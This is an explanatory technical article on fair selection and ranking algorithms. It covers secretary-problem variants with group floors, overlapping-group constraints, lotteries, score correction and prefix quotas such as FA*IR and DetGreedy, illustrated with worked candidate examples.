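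The optimal strategy is to refuse the first N/e candidates, where e is about 2.718, and then accept the first who is better than all of them. The refused candidates form the *warm-up*, which only sets a benchmark. Suppose the warm-up contains r people. The best candidate has a 1/N chance of arriving at any given place j after the warm-up. The employer hires that candidate only if the best of the j − 1 people before them arrived during the warm-up, which has probability r/(j − 1), because otherwise the employer has already hired someone else. The chance of success is the sum of r/(N(j − 1)) over all j after the warm-up, which is about 40% for ten candidates and a warm-up of three. For large N, the sum approaches −x ln x, where x is the fraction r/N. This is highest at x = 1/e, where the chance of success is also 1/e, or about 37%.

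In the *K-choice* version, the employer fills K places and wants the highest total score. One method uses the same warm-up but stores the K best scores from it. After the warm-up, it accepts each candidate who beats the lowest remaining stored score, then deletes that score. The expected total is at least 1/e of the best possible. Researchers call this guaranteed fraction a *competitive ratio* (some papers give its inverse, e).

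In 2005, Robert Kleinberg found a method for filling K places that guarantees a 1 − O(1/√K) share of the best total. The share rises with K, and no method can improve on that rate. The guarantee is less useful for a shortlist, where K is small. *Multiple-Choice Secretary Problem with Predictions* (Yuan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the explicit version 1 − 5/√K, which guarantees half the best total for 100 places and nothing for 25 or fewer.

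### A warm-up for each group

Stoyanovich and colleagues added floors and ceilings and called the result the *diverse K-choice secretary problem*. Their algorithm runs a separate K-choice procedure for each group. In a group of nᵢ people, it rejects the first nᵢ/e, rounded down, and records their floorᵢ highest scores. It then accepts members who beat the lowest recorded score until the group meets its floor. If the number of members still to come falls to the number the group still needs, the algorithm accepts all of them regardless of score, which guarantees the floor.

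When the floors add up to less than K, a further procedure fills the remaining "slack" places by comparing candidates regardless of group. It refuses the first N/e arrivals but records their top scores, one for each slack place. It then accepts any later candidate who beats the lowest recorded score and whose group is below its ceiling. A candidate whose group hasn't met its floor counts towards the floor first. Once there are only as many eligible candidates left as empty places, the algorithm takes them all. The 1/e guarantee applies directly to the floor places in each group. The paper says that it also holds for the slack places but gives no separate proof.

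A single warm-up for everyone would be simpler but can go wrong, as the pool shows. Five places among ten candidates leave too little to learn from, so suppose there are two places, one for a man and one for a woman. The best pair is M1 and W1, whose utility is 1.65. A common warm-up covers the first three arrivals and stores the two best scores, 0.90 and 0.80, so later candidates must beat 0.80. Separate warm-ups cover the first two men and the first woman, so later men must beat 0.90 and later women only 0.60.

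| Arrival | Candidate | Score | One warm-up for everyone | A warm-up per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M4 | 0.80 | warm-up | warm-up |
| 2 | W3 | 0.60 | warm-up | warm-up |
| 3 | M2 | 0.90 | warm-up | warm-up |
| 4 | M6 | 0.55 | refuse | refuse |
| 5 | W1 | 0.70 | refuse | accept |
| 6 | M5 | 0.75 | refuse | refuse |
| 7 | M1 | 0.95 | accept | accept |
| 8 | W2 | 0.65 | refuse | refuse (place filled) |
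| 9 | M3 | 0.85 | refuse (place filled) | refuse (place filled) |
| 10 | W4 | 0.50 | accept (forced) | refuse (place filled) |
| Utility | | | 1.45 | 1.65 |

No woman in the pool scores above 0.80. With the common benchmark, the employer refuses W1 and W2, then has to take W4, the weakest woman, because she is the last. This arrival order favours the per-group method, but in two-thirds of all possible orders the common benchmark is 0.70 or higher, so no later woman can beat it and the place goes to whichever woman arrives last. With separate warm-ups, the employer is forced to take the last woman only when W1 is the first woman to arrive, which happens in one order in four.

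Zehlike and colleagues object that such last-minute choices pass over better-qualified members of the disadvantaged group. They also warn that if the person selected does poorly, the employer may take it as evidence against the whole group.

Separate warm-ups carry a legal risk, however. A woman must score above 0.60 and a man above 0.90, which is close to the separate cut-offs that Title VII forbids in employment-related tests.

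### Slack places and a waiting list

A third place can now go to either sex, and each group has a floor of one and a ceiling of two. The candidates arrive in the same order. The warm-up for this slack place covers the first three arrivals and sets a threshold of 0.90. W1 and M1 fill the floors as before. M1 is the only remaining candidate who beats 0.90, but he counts towards the men's floor, so the slack place stays empty until W4 arrives last and gets it. The total is 2.15, against 2.55 for the best permitted trio of M1, M2 and W1. The loss has little to do with diversity, since both floors were already met when the algorithm rejected M3, who scored 0.85.

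The second algorithm allows a waiting list. For each group, it keeps the best people seen so far, including those from the warm-up, up to the group's ceiling. It stops once every group has produced enough people who beat its benchmark and the lists together hold at least K names, then runs the exact method on the lists. With the same order of arrival, it stops after M1, the seventh candidate, with M1, M2, W1 and W3 waiting, and selects M1, M2 and W1. That is the best possible trio, and the employer doesn't have to see the last three candidates. But M2 has to wait while four more people are interviewed, and he may not be willing to.

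### The experiments

Stoyanovich and colleagues tested both algorithms on real lists of people and on generated data. They measured accuracy by subtracting the dataset's lowest score from every score, then dividing the chosen people's total by the total the exact method reaches under the same bounds.

One test used the 400 richest Americans of 2016, 27 of them women, scored by net worth. The task was to select two men and two women, and each algorithm ran on 100 random orderings of the names. The waiting-list version often matched the exact method. The version without a waiting list did fairly well, but its accuracy varied widely whenever it had to read all 400 names, because its last choices were then forced. Shortening the warm-up to a quarter or a sixteenth of the standard length often gave similar accuracy after reading far fewer candidates.

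The test of separate warm-ups used 10,000 generated candidates in two equal groups. Scores were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 in group A and between 0.5 and 1 in group B. The algorithm chose equal numbers from each group, for a total of between 2 and 100 people. With a common warm-up, accuracy was lower for A than for B at every size. Separate warm-ups improved accuracy for both groups and brought them to similar levels.

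Even then, accuracy varied more when a group was small. With ten people selected in proportion to group size, the variance in accuracy was 0.019 when A made up half the pool, 0.075 at a quarter and 0.080 at a tenth. When a group has few members and few places, the algorithm has little to learn from and little chance to average out a bad pick. The waiting-list version showed no significant difference.

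These results are good evidence for separate warm-ups, since the comparison changes only that feature. They are weaker evidence about hiring, because the scores in the experiments, such as fortunes and astronauts' flight hours, are known exactly, and an interviewer's impression is not. The experiments also shuffled the candidates, which guaranteed that the assumption of random order held.

### Online selection since 2025

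Recent work relaxes these assumptions one at a time. In Yuan and colleagues' model, the employer has a predicted score for each applicant, for instance from résumés, and learns the true score at interview. Their algorithm accepts the people with the K highest predictions until one prediction turns out to be badly wrong, then switches to Kleinberg's method. If every prediction is within 10% of the truth, a shortlist of any ordinary size has a total score at least 82% of the highest possible.

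The model does not include groups, and its guarantee can hold even when the predictions are consistently biased against one. Suppose the predictions put every woman at 0.8 of her true score. With five places to fill, the algorithm switches only if the error exceeds 50%, so it never switches and accepts five men. Their total score is 97% of the best possible, although W1 and W2 both belong in the true top five.

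One answer is never to compare people across groups. In *Fairness and Bias in Online Selection*, Correa, Cristi and colleagues (2025) study how to choose one candidate when the employer can compare only members of the same group, but knows the probability that each group's best member is the best overall. They found that earlier algorithms for such problems were either very unfair or very inefficient, and constructed optimal fair ones. *Impact of Bias on Hiring and School Admissions*, a talk abstract from the Fields Institute, applies similar reasoning when bias multiplies one group's scores by an unknown factor. Methods that ignore groups can then fall short, and selecting from each group in parallel counteracts the bias. As with a floor, this works because a constant factor does not change the order within each group.

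*Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) models an employer who decides whom to examine next and must select equal numbers from two groups on average. The optimal policy gives each candidate a priority number, then raises it by a fixed amount for the group that would otherwise get fewer selections and lowers it by the same amount for the other. This changes how the two groups are interleaved but not the order within each group. Equal selection on average is a weaker requirement than a minimum count for each shortlist. For example, an employer who tosses a coin and then searches only among men or only among women meets it, even though every shortlist is single-sex.

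Other researchers don't assume a random order and instead plan for the worst possible one. In Zargari, Nekouyan and colleagues (2025), *Online Multi-Class Selection with Group Fairness Guarantee*, the employer knows the range of scores but not how many people will come from each group. The algorithm reserves places for each group and gives them to the first members who arrive, whatever their scores. Later arrivals must clear a threshold that rises as the unreserved places fill. In the order above, with one place reserved for each sex, it would accept M4 and W3, for a total score of 1.40. Zargari and colleagues acknowledge that this favours early arrivals with low scores, so they also propose a softer rule that compares the total score each group receives, without reserving a fixed number of places.

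Hu, Li and Wu (2025), in *Diversity-Fair Online Selection*, assume that the employer knows exactly how many people are in each of d groups, which may overlap, but not when they will arrive. They aim to maximize the weighted expected number of places for the group that gets the fewest, and they ignore scores. They prove that no method can guarantee more than the order of 1/√d of what perfect foresight would achieve, and their own method guarantees 1/(13.7√d), which is 5% for two groups. An employer who picks one group at random and fills the places with its first members to arrive is guaranteed 1/d, or 50% for two groups. The new guarantee is higher only above 186 groups, although the method may do much better in practice than its guarantee.

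*Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin, 2025) uses "fairness" in a different sense. It considers a hiring board whose members disagree, such as theoretical and applied mathematicians who each prefer candidates from their own field, and asks that each faction's preferences count in proportion to its size. The paper proves that when members give graded scores and candidates arrive in arbitrary order, no rule that accepts or refuses each candidate immediately can guarantee even a fixed fraction of this proportionality. Because refusals are final, the rule has to accept each faction's early favourite in case nobody better follows, and it may then have no places left for candidates whom the whole board prefers.

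### Wrong group sizes and orders that are not random

Forced choices can guarantee a group's minimum only if the algorithm knows when the last member of that group has arrived. Stoyanovich and colleagues reason that an employer can know the group sizes in advance because applicants declare their group. But many applicants don't declare it, as the CVs at Jobindex showed, and some withdraw.

Overestimating the number of women who will come is much more harmful than underestimating it. Suppose the employer filling the two places from this pool expects five women and only four come. Whenever W1 is the first woman to arrive, none of the others can beat her score, and the algorithm rejects the fourth woman because a fifth is still expected. The floor therefore fails in a quarter of all arrival orders. If the employer instead expects three women, the forced choice comes one woman too early, but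 the floor always holds and the average score of the woman selected drops only from 0.652 to 0.640. An employer who is unsure should therefore use the low end of the estimate.

Hu and colleagues found a sharper effect in their setting. If the totals may be wrong by any fixed percentage, however small, the best possible guarantee falls from the order of 1/√d to the order of 1/d. They caution that this describes the worst case, in which the errors and the order of arrival are together as bad as possible for the employer, and that a small error may do less harm in practice.

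The order of arrival matters just as much. If the recruiter sees the pool from the highest score to the lowest, perhaps because a search tool has already ranked it, M1, M2 and W1 fall in the warm-ups. Nobody later beats them, so the algorithm ends with M6 and W4, the worst pair that the floors allow. If the order is reversed, the algorithm stops too soon, at M4 and W3, for a total of 1.40. Separate warm-ups do cope when women hear about a vacancy later than men, which is a common irregularity. Each group's warm-up counts only its own members, so the floor places need random order only within each group.

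An employer can produce a random order by shuffling a batch of applications before reading them. This is useful when the employer has all the applications but can learn the candidates' true scores only by interviewing them, and good candidates will not wait for the last interview. An employer who has already scored the whole batch can usually run the exact method instead.

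## Candidates who belong to several groups at once

The exact method for filling a shortlist works only if each person belongs to one group. If an employer sets minimums for both gender and race, a Black woman counts towards two of them. The highest-scoring shortlist that meets every minimum may then leave out the strongest women or the strongest Black candidates and include weaker ones from the same group.

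### Twelve candidates and four places

Yang and colleagues show the effect with twelve applicants for a committee of four. The table gives each applicant's score.

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A 99, B 98 | E 91, F 91 | I 87, J 87 |
| Women | C 96, D 95 | G 90, H 89 | K 86, L 83 |

The committee must have two men, two women and at least one person of each race. Choosing by score alone would give A, B, C and D, whose scores total 388 but who are all White. The best committee that meets the constraints is A, B, G and K, with a total of 373. Its two women, G and K, are chosen over C and D, the two highest-scoring women. G is also chosen over two Black men who scored 91, and K over two Asian men who scored 87.

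This happens because G and K each meet two requirements with one place, which leaves two places for A and B, the top scorers overall. A committee of A, C, E and K totals 372, one point less, and includes the top man, the top woman, the top White candidate and a top Black candidate.

### Measuring fairness within a group

*In-group fairness* means that the members chosen from a group are its highest scorers. The exact method always satisfies this condition when groups don't overlap. If groups overlap, it may be impossible to satisfy it for every group at once, so Yang and colleagues propose two ways to measure how far a selection falls short.

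*IGF-Ratio* is the lowest score among the group's chosen members divided by the highest score among its rejected members. If no rejected member outscored a chosen one, the ratio is set to 1, which means fully fair. For women, the committee of A, B, G and K has a ratio of 0.90, which is K's score of 86 divided by C's 96. With A, C, E and K, the ratio is 86/95, or 0.91. The ratio barely changes even though the best woman is now chosen, because it depends on only two people's scores.

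For each chosen member of a group, *IGF-Aggregated* divides the total score of the chosen members who scored at least as high by the total score of all the group's members who scored at least as high. The group's value is the lowest of these ratios. In the first committee, G gives 90/(96 + 95 + 90) = 0.32 and K gives (90 + 86)/(96 + 95 + 90 + 89 + 86) = 0.39, so the value for women is 0.32. In the second, C gives 1 and K gives (96 + 86)/456 = 0.40, so the value is 0.40.

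The next table gives both measures for every group, treating E as just ahead of F.

| Group | Ratio: A, B, G, K | Ratio: A, C, E, K | Aggregated: A, B, G, K | Aggregated: A, C, E, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Women | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| White | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Black | 0.99 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Asian | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The two measures give very different results for the Asian candidates. K scored one point less than I and J, so the ratio is almost 1, but the aggregated measure is low because K is third in the group. An employer who regards a one-point gap as noise should prefer the ratio.

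### Why overlapping groups are hard to compute

Celis and colleagues proved that when candidates can belong to three or more groups, even deciding whether any list meets all the constraints is *NP-hard*. No known algorithm is guaranteed to solve such a problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of its size.

Their proof uses a known hard problem, which is to decide whether n teams with no members in common can be picked from a list of possible three-person teams. It treats each team as a candidate and each of the team's members as a label, and allows at most one chosen candidate per label. A valid shortlist of n candidates then exists exactly when n such teams exist, so a fast method for finding shortlists would also solve the team problem. Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2017), in *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints*, found that the shortlist problem remains hard even if the shortlist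 may miss its required size or break the constraints by some margin.

Choosing an unordered committee is easier when each person has only two labels. *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for minimum and maximum counts on two attributes, such as gender and seniority. The problem can be modeled as water flowing through pipes, where each candidate is a pipe from their gender to their seniority level that can carry one unit. The constraints limit how much water passes through each gender and each seniority level, and standard methods for network flow find the best solution quickly. This model doesn't extend to a third attribute, because each candidate would need a pipe with three ends. Celis and colleagues left the two-label case open for ranked lists with constraints on every prefix.

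The hardness results describe worst cases with many labels, and employers usually have few. Celis and colleagues also gave an exact algorithm whose running time grows roughly as n^q, where n is the number of places and q the number of label combinations. Two genders and three races make six combinations, so n^q is 4,096 for four places but a trillion for 100. For longer lists, Yang and colleagues use integer programming instead.

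### The integer program

An *integer program* is a problem of maximising a total subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Here xᵢₚ is 1 if candidate i takes place p and 0 otherwise, and xᵢ is 1 if candidate i gets any place and 0 otherwise. The total is the sum of xᵢ × sᵢ, where sᵢ is candidate i's score. Each place holds at most one person, and each group must meet its floor in every prefix.

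The remaining inequalities control in-group fairness. For each group v, aᵥ stands for the lowest chosen score and bᵥ for the highest rejected score, and the operator sets a minimum ratio qᵥ:

- aᵥ ≤ (λ − (λ − 1)xᵢ) × sᵢ, for every member i of v
- bᵥ ≥ (1 − xᵢ) × sᵢ, for every member i of v
- aᵥ ≥ qᵥ × bᵥ

The constant λ is the highest score in the pool divided by the lowest. If the program chooses candidate i, then xᵢ is 1 and the first inequality becomes aᵥ ≤ sᵢ. If it rejects the candidate, the limit on aᵥ becomes λ × sᵢ, which is at least the highest score in the pool and so restricts nothing. The second inequality takes effect only for rejected candidates. For the aggregated measure, a similar set of inequalities compares sums of scores.

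The program needs a value of qᵥ for each group, and setting them all to 1 is usually impossible. Yang and colleagues choose the values by the *leximin* rule, which makes the worst-off group's value as high as possible, then the second-worst group's, and so on. The procedure tries 0.5 for every group, then 0.75 if the program has a solution or 0.25 if it doesn't, and keeps halving the interval until it finds the highest value that all groups can reach. It fixes that value for the group that keeps it from rising further, then repeats the search for the others.

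For the twelve applicants, the leximin rule with IGF-Ratio selects A, C, E and K. The committee must include an Asian candidate. If that person is a man, A or B must be left out, so the men's ratio is at most 87/98, or 0.89. If that person is a woman, C or D must be left out, so the women's ratio is at most 86/95, or 0.91. The second option is better, and it requires selecting C and K as the two women. Choosing A and E then gives men the best ratio still available.

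### What balancing cost in the experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. One came from a US survey of medical spending and covered 5,110 people in eight racial groups and two age groups, scored by how often they had sought medical care. The other covered 51 US computer science departments, grouped by size and region and scored by publications. The researchers set floors close to proportional representation in every prefix, and selected 20 to 100 people and 8 to 16 departments.

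Before balancing, both measures were below 0.1 for some groups in the survey and very high for others. They were lowest for young people and American Indians. Choosing a young American Indian counted toward two minimums but used only one place, so the program tended to choose one who was not among the top scorers of either group and gave the place it saved to a high scorer from another group. Small departments and those in the southern regions were affected in the same way.

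Leximin balancing raised the lowest values and narrowed the gaps between groups. On the aggregated measure, American Indians gained a lot and White people lost, especially in longer lists. The next table shows the utility lost as a percentage of the best total without constraints.

| Dataset | Loss from the floors | Extra loss, balancing the ratio | Extra loss, balancing the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
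| Medical survey | 28–34% | 3–7% | 1–5% |
| Departments | 11–20% | 1–3% | 0–9% |

Most of the loss came from the floors, and balancing usually added little. In the committee of four, the floors likewise remove 15 of 388 points and balancing removes one. The size of these losses depends on how the scores are spread. A few people make far more medical visits than everyone else, whereas job-match scores may be much closer together. The slowest programs took a few minutes, which is acceptable for one admissions round but too slow for a search engine.

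### When Black women are left out

The balanced committee of A, C, E and K has two women and one Black member, but no Black woman. The leximin rule forced this result by giving both women's places to C and K, so only a Black man could meet the floor for Black candidates. IGF-Ratio didn't reflect the loss because nobody had defined Black women as a group.

Scores can produce the same result without any balancing. A and K are in both committees, so the choice is between B with G, who total 188, and C with E, who total 187. If the system marked both Black women down by two points, B and G would total 186 and the algorithm would choose C and E, who also satisfy every constraint. In general, when both floors bind, the algorithm drops Black women if the gap between their scores and White men's is larger than the gaps for White women and Black men added together.

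Separate minimums for women and Black people can be met without selecting any Black women. Suppose there are 100 applicants for 20 places, with 25 applicants from each combination of Black or White and male or female, and the selection must include at least ten women and at least ten Black people. Ten White women and ten Black men would meet both minimums.

Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, studied the loss this causes when the scores are biased. They assume that true scores follow the same distribution in every group, and that the bias against someone in two groups is the product of the two groups' factors. If women's scores are 0.8 of their true value and so are Black people's, then Black women's are 0.64. Separate floors fix only the total numbers of women and Black people chosen, so biased scores still affect how many come from each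 of the four combinations. Among people with a true ability of 1, a White man and a Black woman have recorded scores totalling 1.64, while a White woman and a Black man total 1.6. The algorithm therefore chooses too many White men and Black women from 100 applicants like those above. If Black women's scores were 0.5 of their true value, it would choose too few of both.

Mehrotra and colleagues proved that in their model no set of separate floors for each group can recover all the value lost to bias. When true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in some cases even the best separate floors reach only 8/9 of the total value that an unbiased selection would achieve. Roughly proportional floors for each combination of groups recover almost all of that value, whatever the size of the bias.

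Such floors work poorly on short lists, however. Fairness for every combination normally ensures fairness for each attribute, as *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) notes, but rounding can undo this. The twelve applicants form six combinations of two people each, and each combination's proportional share of the four places is 0.67. Every floor rounds down to zero, so women are guaranteed no places. Adding attributes makes the problem worse, because the number of combinations grows exponentially and each has fewer people, as *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) points out. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) describes a compromise for citizens' assemblies, which are panels of randomly chosen citizens who advise on policy. An organiser can set joint quotas for gender and race and a separate quota for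 income.

### Sharing the loss by lottery

Under a fixed rule, the same people lose out every time. In the pool of ten, if at least two of the five people interviewed must be women, M4 and M5 always lose their interviews. The method in *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) instead draws each list at random from the lists that meet the constraints. It sets the probabilities to make the worst-off person's average outcome as good as possible, then the next worst-off person's, and so on.

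For example, four men and four women are ranked by score, and each gender must hold at least half the places, rounded down, in the top three, the top four and so on. The best single list moves one man down two places and another down one. A lottery over four valid lists moves each man down 0.75 places on average, so the men still lose three places in total but share the loss equally.

The algorithm builds such a lottery step by step. At each step, it gives extra weight to the people who are doing worst, finds the best valid list for those weights, and adds that list to the mixture. This is fast only if it can find each best list quickly. It can when groups don't overlap, which is what García-Soriano and Bonchi assume. They do not offer a method for overlapping floors on gender, race and age.

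The lottery was tested on the top 1,000 men and top 1,000 women in India's 2009 engineering entrance exam, where only four women were in the top 100. With the strictest floor, about 30% women, the best single list moved someone down 358 places. Under the lottery, the largest average drop for any candidate was 186 places, and a ranking measure similar to NDCG fell by less than 1%. That measure covers all 2,000 places, so it is a poor guide to how much quality a short list would lose.

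The lottery's drawbacks are larger in the pool of ten. Suppose the order of the five interviews doesn't matter, only who gets one. The lottery then gives each of M1 to M5 a 60% chance and each of the four women a 50% chance. The average utility is 3.78, compared with 4.05 for the fixed list. M1, the best candidate, gets no interview in 40% of draws, and W4 is as likely to get one as W1. García-Soriano and Bonchi prove that a higher scorer never has a worse average position than a lower scorer in the same group, but any single draw can violate in-group fairness.

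Citizens' assemblies already use lotteries of this kind. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes algorithms that make volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow, the first of which used leximin. Volunteers for an assembly have no scores, so equal chances seem natural there. An employer who trusts its candidates' scores has a reason to refuse a lottery, but that reason is weaker if the employer doubts that small differences in score are meaningful.

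### Changing the scores

Another option is to correct the scores before ranking anyone. In *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020) start with a causal model, which consists of a diagram showing which variables influence which others and an equation for each variable. They estimate how gender and race affect the score, including any extra effect of belonging to two disadvantaged groups. They then compute the score each person would have had as a member of one reference group, such as Black women, keeping the part of the person's original score that the model can't explain, and rank everyone by the new scores.

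In one invented dataset, a moving company scores applicants partly on weight-lifting, with each point adding 0.8 to the overall score. Being a woman lowers the weight-lifting result by 1 and directly lowers the overall score by 0.12. Being Black lowers the overall score by 0.08. The operator has to decide whether weight-lifting is a legitimate reason for women to score lower. If it is, the correction for a Black woman relative to a White man is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. If it isn't, the correction also includes the 0.80 lost through weight-lifting, for a total of 1.00.

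This decision can change the result completely. The team also re-ranked 4,162 people, about 69% of them Black, by their scores from COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending. Those with the lowest predicted risk came first. When the model treated past arrests as a product of racial discrimination, the first 500 people were all Black. The data can't settle whether that assumption is right. The method also requires that no unmeasured factor distort the estimated effects, and it does not guarantee any group a set number of places.

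The method also has a legal problem in US hiring, because it adjusts scores by race and sex, which Title VII forbids for employment-related tests. Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, avoids separate adjustments by looking for one scoring formula that applies to everyone and meets the floors. In Cai's example, a college that weights grades and test scores equally admits 500 students, including 150 women and 30 Black students, which is below its floors of 200 and 50. The algorithm searches for the smallest change in the weights that meets both floors, perhaps to 0.54 for grades and 0.46 for tests.

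There may be no such formula within the range the college will accept. When scores tie at the cut-off, checking a formula is NP-hard for many groups, although it is fast for a few groups and a short list. Cai suggests adding "Black Female" as a group with its own floor, which would directly address the lack of Black women. One formula for everyone would still fall under the Office of Legal Counsel's objection to neutral measures meant to change the racial balance.

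## Minimum counts at every position of a ranked list

A group can meet its floor over a whole list and still be nearly absent from the first page. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. A search for "economist" returned 11 women among the first 40 people, which satisfies a 25% floor of ten women. But only one woman was in the first ten, where the same floor requires two. In the results for "market research analyst", women were instead concentrated near the top, with 80% of the first ten places and 57% of the first 40.

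The usual remedy is to apply the rounded-down floor to every prefix. A list in which every group meets its floor in every prefix is a *feasible ranking*. Some algorithms also apply a ceiling to every prefix, equal to the group's target share of the places, rounded up. Rounding is necessary because a group's share of the places is rarely a whole number. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) gives the example of a 50% rule for three places, which no list could satisfy unless the rule accepted either one or two members of the group.

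With two groups, a greedy method finds the best feasible list. It fills the places in order, giving each one to the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose group is still below its maximum. Celis and colleagues proved that this method is optimal when the only constraints are maximums and each person belongs to one group. Minimums for two groups can be handled this way because a minimum for one group is a maximum for the other. For three or more groups with both minimums and maximums, they find the best list by solving a network-flow problem, in time that grows roughly as the number of candidates times the square of the number of places.

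An operator can also check fewer prefixes. *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (Ando and Yokoi, 2026) gives an algorithm for finding the list that meets quotas at chosen prefixes and reverses the fewest pairs of people relative to the original order. The algorithm picks the best set of people for each checkpoint separately, then puts the smallest set first, followed by the people each larger set adds. In the pool of ten, requiring two women in the first five places reverses four pairs, because W1 and W2 both move ahead of M4 and M5. If the operator also requires one woman in the first three, W1 passes M3 as well, for a total of five. These two checkpoints produce the same list as checking all ten prefixes.

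### FA\*IR: floors from a statistical test

A fair process with a 40% target would sometimes put three or four men first by chance. Zehlike and Hajian's team set minimum counts that allow for this. They model a fair ranking as a series of weighted coin tosses in which each place goes to the next-best woman with probability p, the target share, and otherwise to the next-best man. A prefix fails the test if the chance of getting that few women or fewer is at most a significance level α, which they set at 0.1.

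With p = 0.4, the chance of no woman in the first four places is 0.6⁴, or 0.130, so an all-male top four passes. For five places it is 0.6⁵, or 0.078, so the top five needs at least one woman. The chance of at most one woman is 0.106 in eight places, which passes, and 0.071 in nine, so the top nine needs at least two. The table compares these minimums with the simple rule of rounding down.

| First k places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
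|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women required: 40%, rounded down | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Women required: FA\*IR at α = 0.1, before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The algorithm first computes this table and sorts each group by score. At each place, it adds the best remaining woman if the list would otherwise fall below the minimum number of women. If not, it adds the best remaining person of either sex. In the pool of ten, it gives the first five places to M1, M2, M3, M4 and W1, for a utility of 4.20. Only M5 loses an interview, to W1, who scored 0.05 less.

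The table needs a correction because the algorithm tests many prefixes, and each test gives a fair list another chance to fail. Of the five-place lists that the coin-toss process produces, 7.8% fall below the floors above. Lists of ten also fail if they have one woman in the first five places and none in the next four, which adds 3.4 points and brings the total to 11.1%. For lists of twelve, the total is 14.0%. Zehlike and colleagues compute this probability place by place, tracking the number of women in the lists that have passed so far, and then search for the stricter α that brings the overall failure rate back to 10%.

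Their corrected α for a 40% share is 0.0222 for a list of 100 places and 0.0099 for 1,000. The standard correction for 100 independent tests would give about 0.001, which is far too strict here because the tests overlap. The first nine places and the first ten share nine people, so their tests mostly pass or fail together.

The correction weakens the guarantee at the top of the list. With α at 0.0222, the first woman isn't required until eighth place, and with α at 0.0099, not until tenth. The minimum number of women on the first page therefore depends on the length of the whole list, even if no recruiter reads past that page.

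Another weakness of FA\*IR is that it tests each list separately for whether chance could explain it. A platform whose scores always put men first could return four men and then one woman in every search and pass the uncorrected test each time, even though only 13% of searches would start with four men under the coin-toss model. A platform that relies on the test therefore also needs to add up results across searches.

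In the experiments, the loss in quality was small on average. One experiment used COMPAS scores to rank 1,000 people by predicted risk of reoffending, lowest first. With a 50% target, the share of Black people rose from 25% to 46%, and NDCG was 0.986. The share stayed below 50% because the test allows a shortfall that chance could explain. *FairSearch* (2019) is a software tool that applies FA\*IR to results a search system has already ranked.

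### DetGreedy

FA\*IR handles only one protected group. Geyik and colleagues wanted a method for any number of groups, so they wrote four algorithms that apply the simple rounded minimum counts.

The first, DetGreedy, fills one place at a time. If any groups would fall below their floors, it picks the highest scorer from those groups. Otherwise, it picks the highest scorer from all groups below their ceilings. The table shows the steps for the pool of ten, with targets of 60% men and 40% women.

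| Place | Men so far (floor–ceiling) | Women so far (floor–ceiling) | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–1) | M1, 0.95 | highest score |
| 2 | 1 (1–2) | 0 (0–1) | M2, 0.90 | highest score |
| 3 | 2 (1–2) | 0 (1–2) | W1, 0.70 | women below floor |
| 4 | 2 (2–3) | 1 (1–2) | M3, 0.85 | highest score |
| 5 | 3 (3–3) | 1 (2–2) | W2, 0.65 | women below floor |

This is the list that the greedy method of Celis and colleagues gives, so with two groups DetGreedy finds the best feasible ranking.

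DetGreedy applies its ceilings to every group, including disadvantaged ones. If women are 57% of the matching market research analysts, it allows at most six women in the first ten places, even if eight of the ten best scorers are women. FA\*IR, with women as the protected group, would not change that list. Geyik and colleagues defend the ceiling because extra places for one group reduce another's share. This is reasonable if an operator wants results to mirror the pool, but an operator who set the target to correct a bias against women has no reason to cap them.

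### Why four groups can break it

A greedy choice can leave too few places to meet later floors. Geyik and colleagues give an example with four groups, where A and B each have a target of 40% and C and D each have 10%. The highest scorer comes from D and the next from C. All the floors are zero for the first two places, so DetGreedy gives them to these two people. At the third place, the floors for A and B both rise to one (40% of three is 1.2, rounded down), and a single place can't satisfy both.

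This never happens with three groups or fewer. Each group's minimum rises by at most one per place, so the list can fail only if two groups both need one more person at the same place. That can't happen with two groups, because if both were below their exact shares of the places so far, together they would have fewer people than there are places.

With three groups, suppose the first two are short of their exact shares of the places so far by x and y, both fractions of a place. The third group is then ahead by x + y, which must be less than 1 because its ceiling keeps it from being a whole place ahead. If the floors of the first two groups both rose at the next place, x plus the first group's proportion would be at least 1, and so would y plus the second group's proportion. The two proportions would then add up to more than 1, which is impossible because all three add up to 1. With four groups,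 both floors can rise at once, because the other two groups can each be almost a whole place ahead.

### Three algorithms that look further down the list

DetCons and DetRelaxed are meant to prevent this by preparing for floors before they take effect. They handle groups below their floors the same way DetGreedy does. When no group is below its floor, DetCons chooses the group whose floor will rise soonest, regardless of its next candidate's score.

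In Geyik and colleagues' example, three groups have targets of 55%, 30% and 15%, and the first nine places hold five, three and one of their members. The 30% group already has the maximum of three members allowed in the first ten places. The 55% group needs a sixth member by place 11 and the 15% group needs a second by place 14, so DetCons gives the tenth place to the 55% group, whose deadline comes first. DetCons calculates these deadlines as fractions (10.9 and 13.3). DetRelaxed rounds them up to whole places and, if two groups then have the same deadline, picks the higher-scoring candidate.

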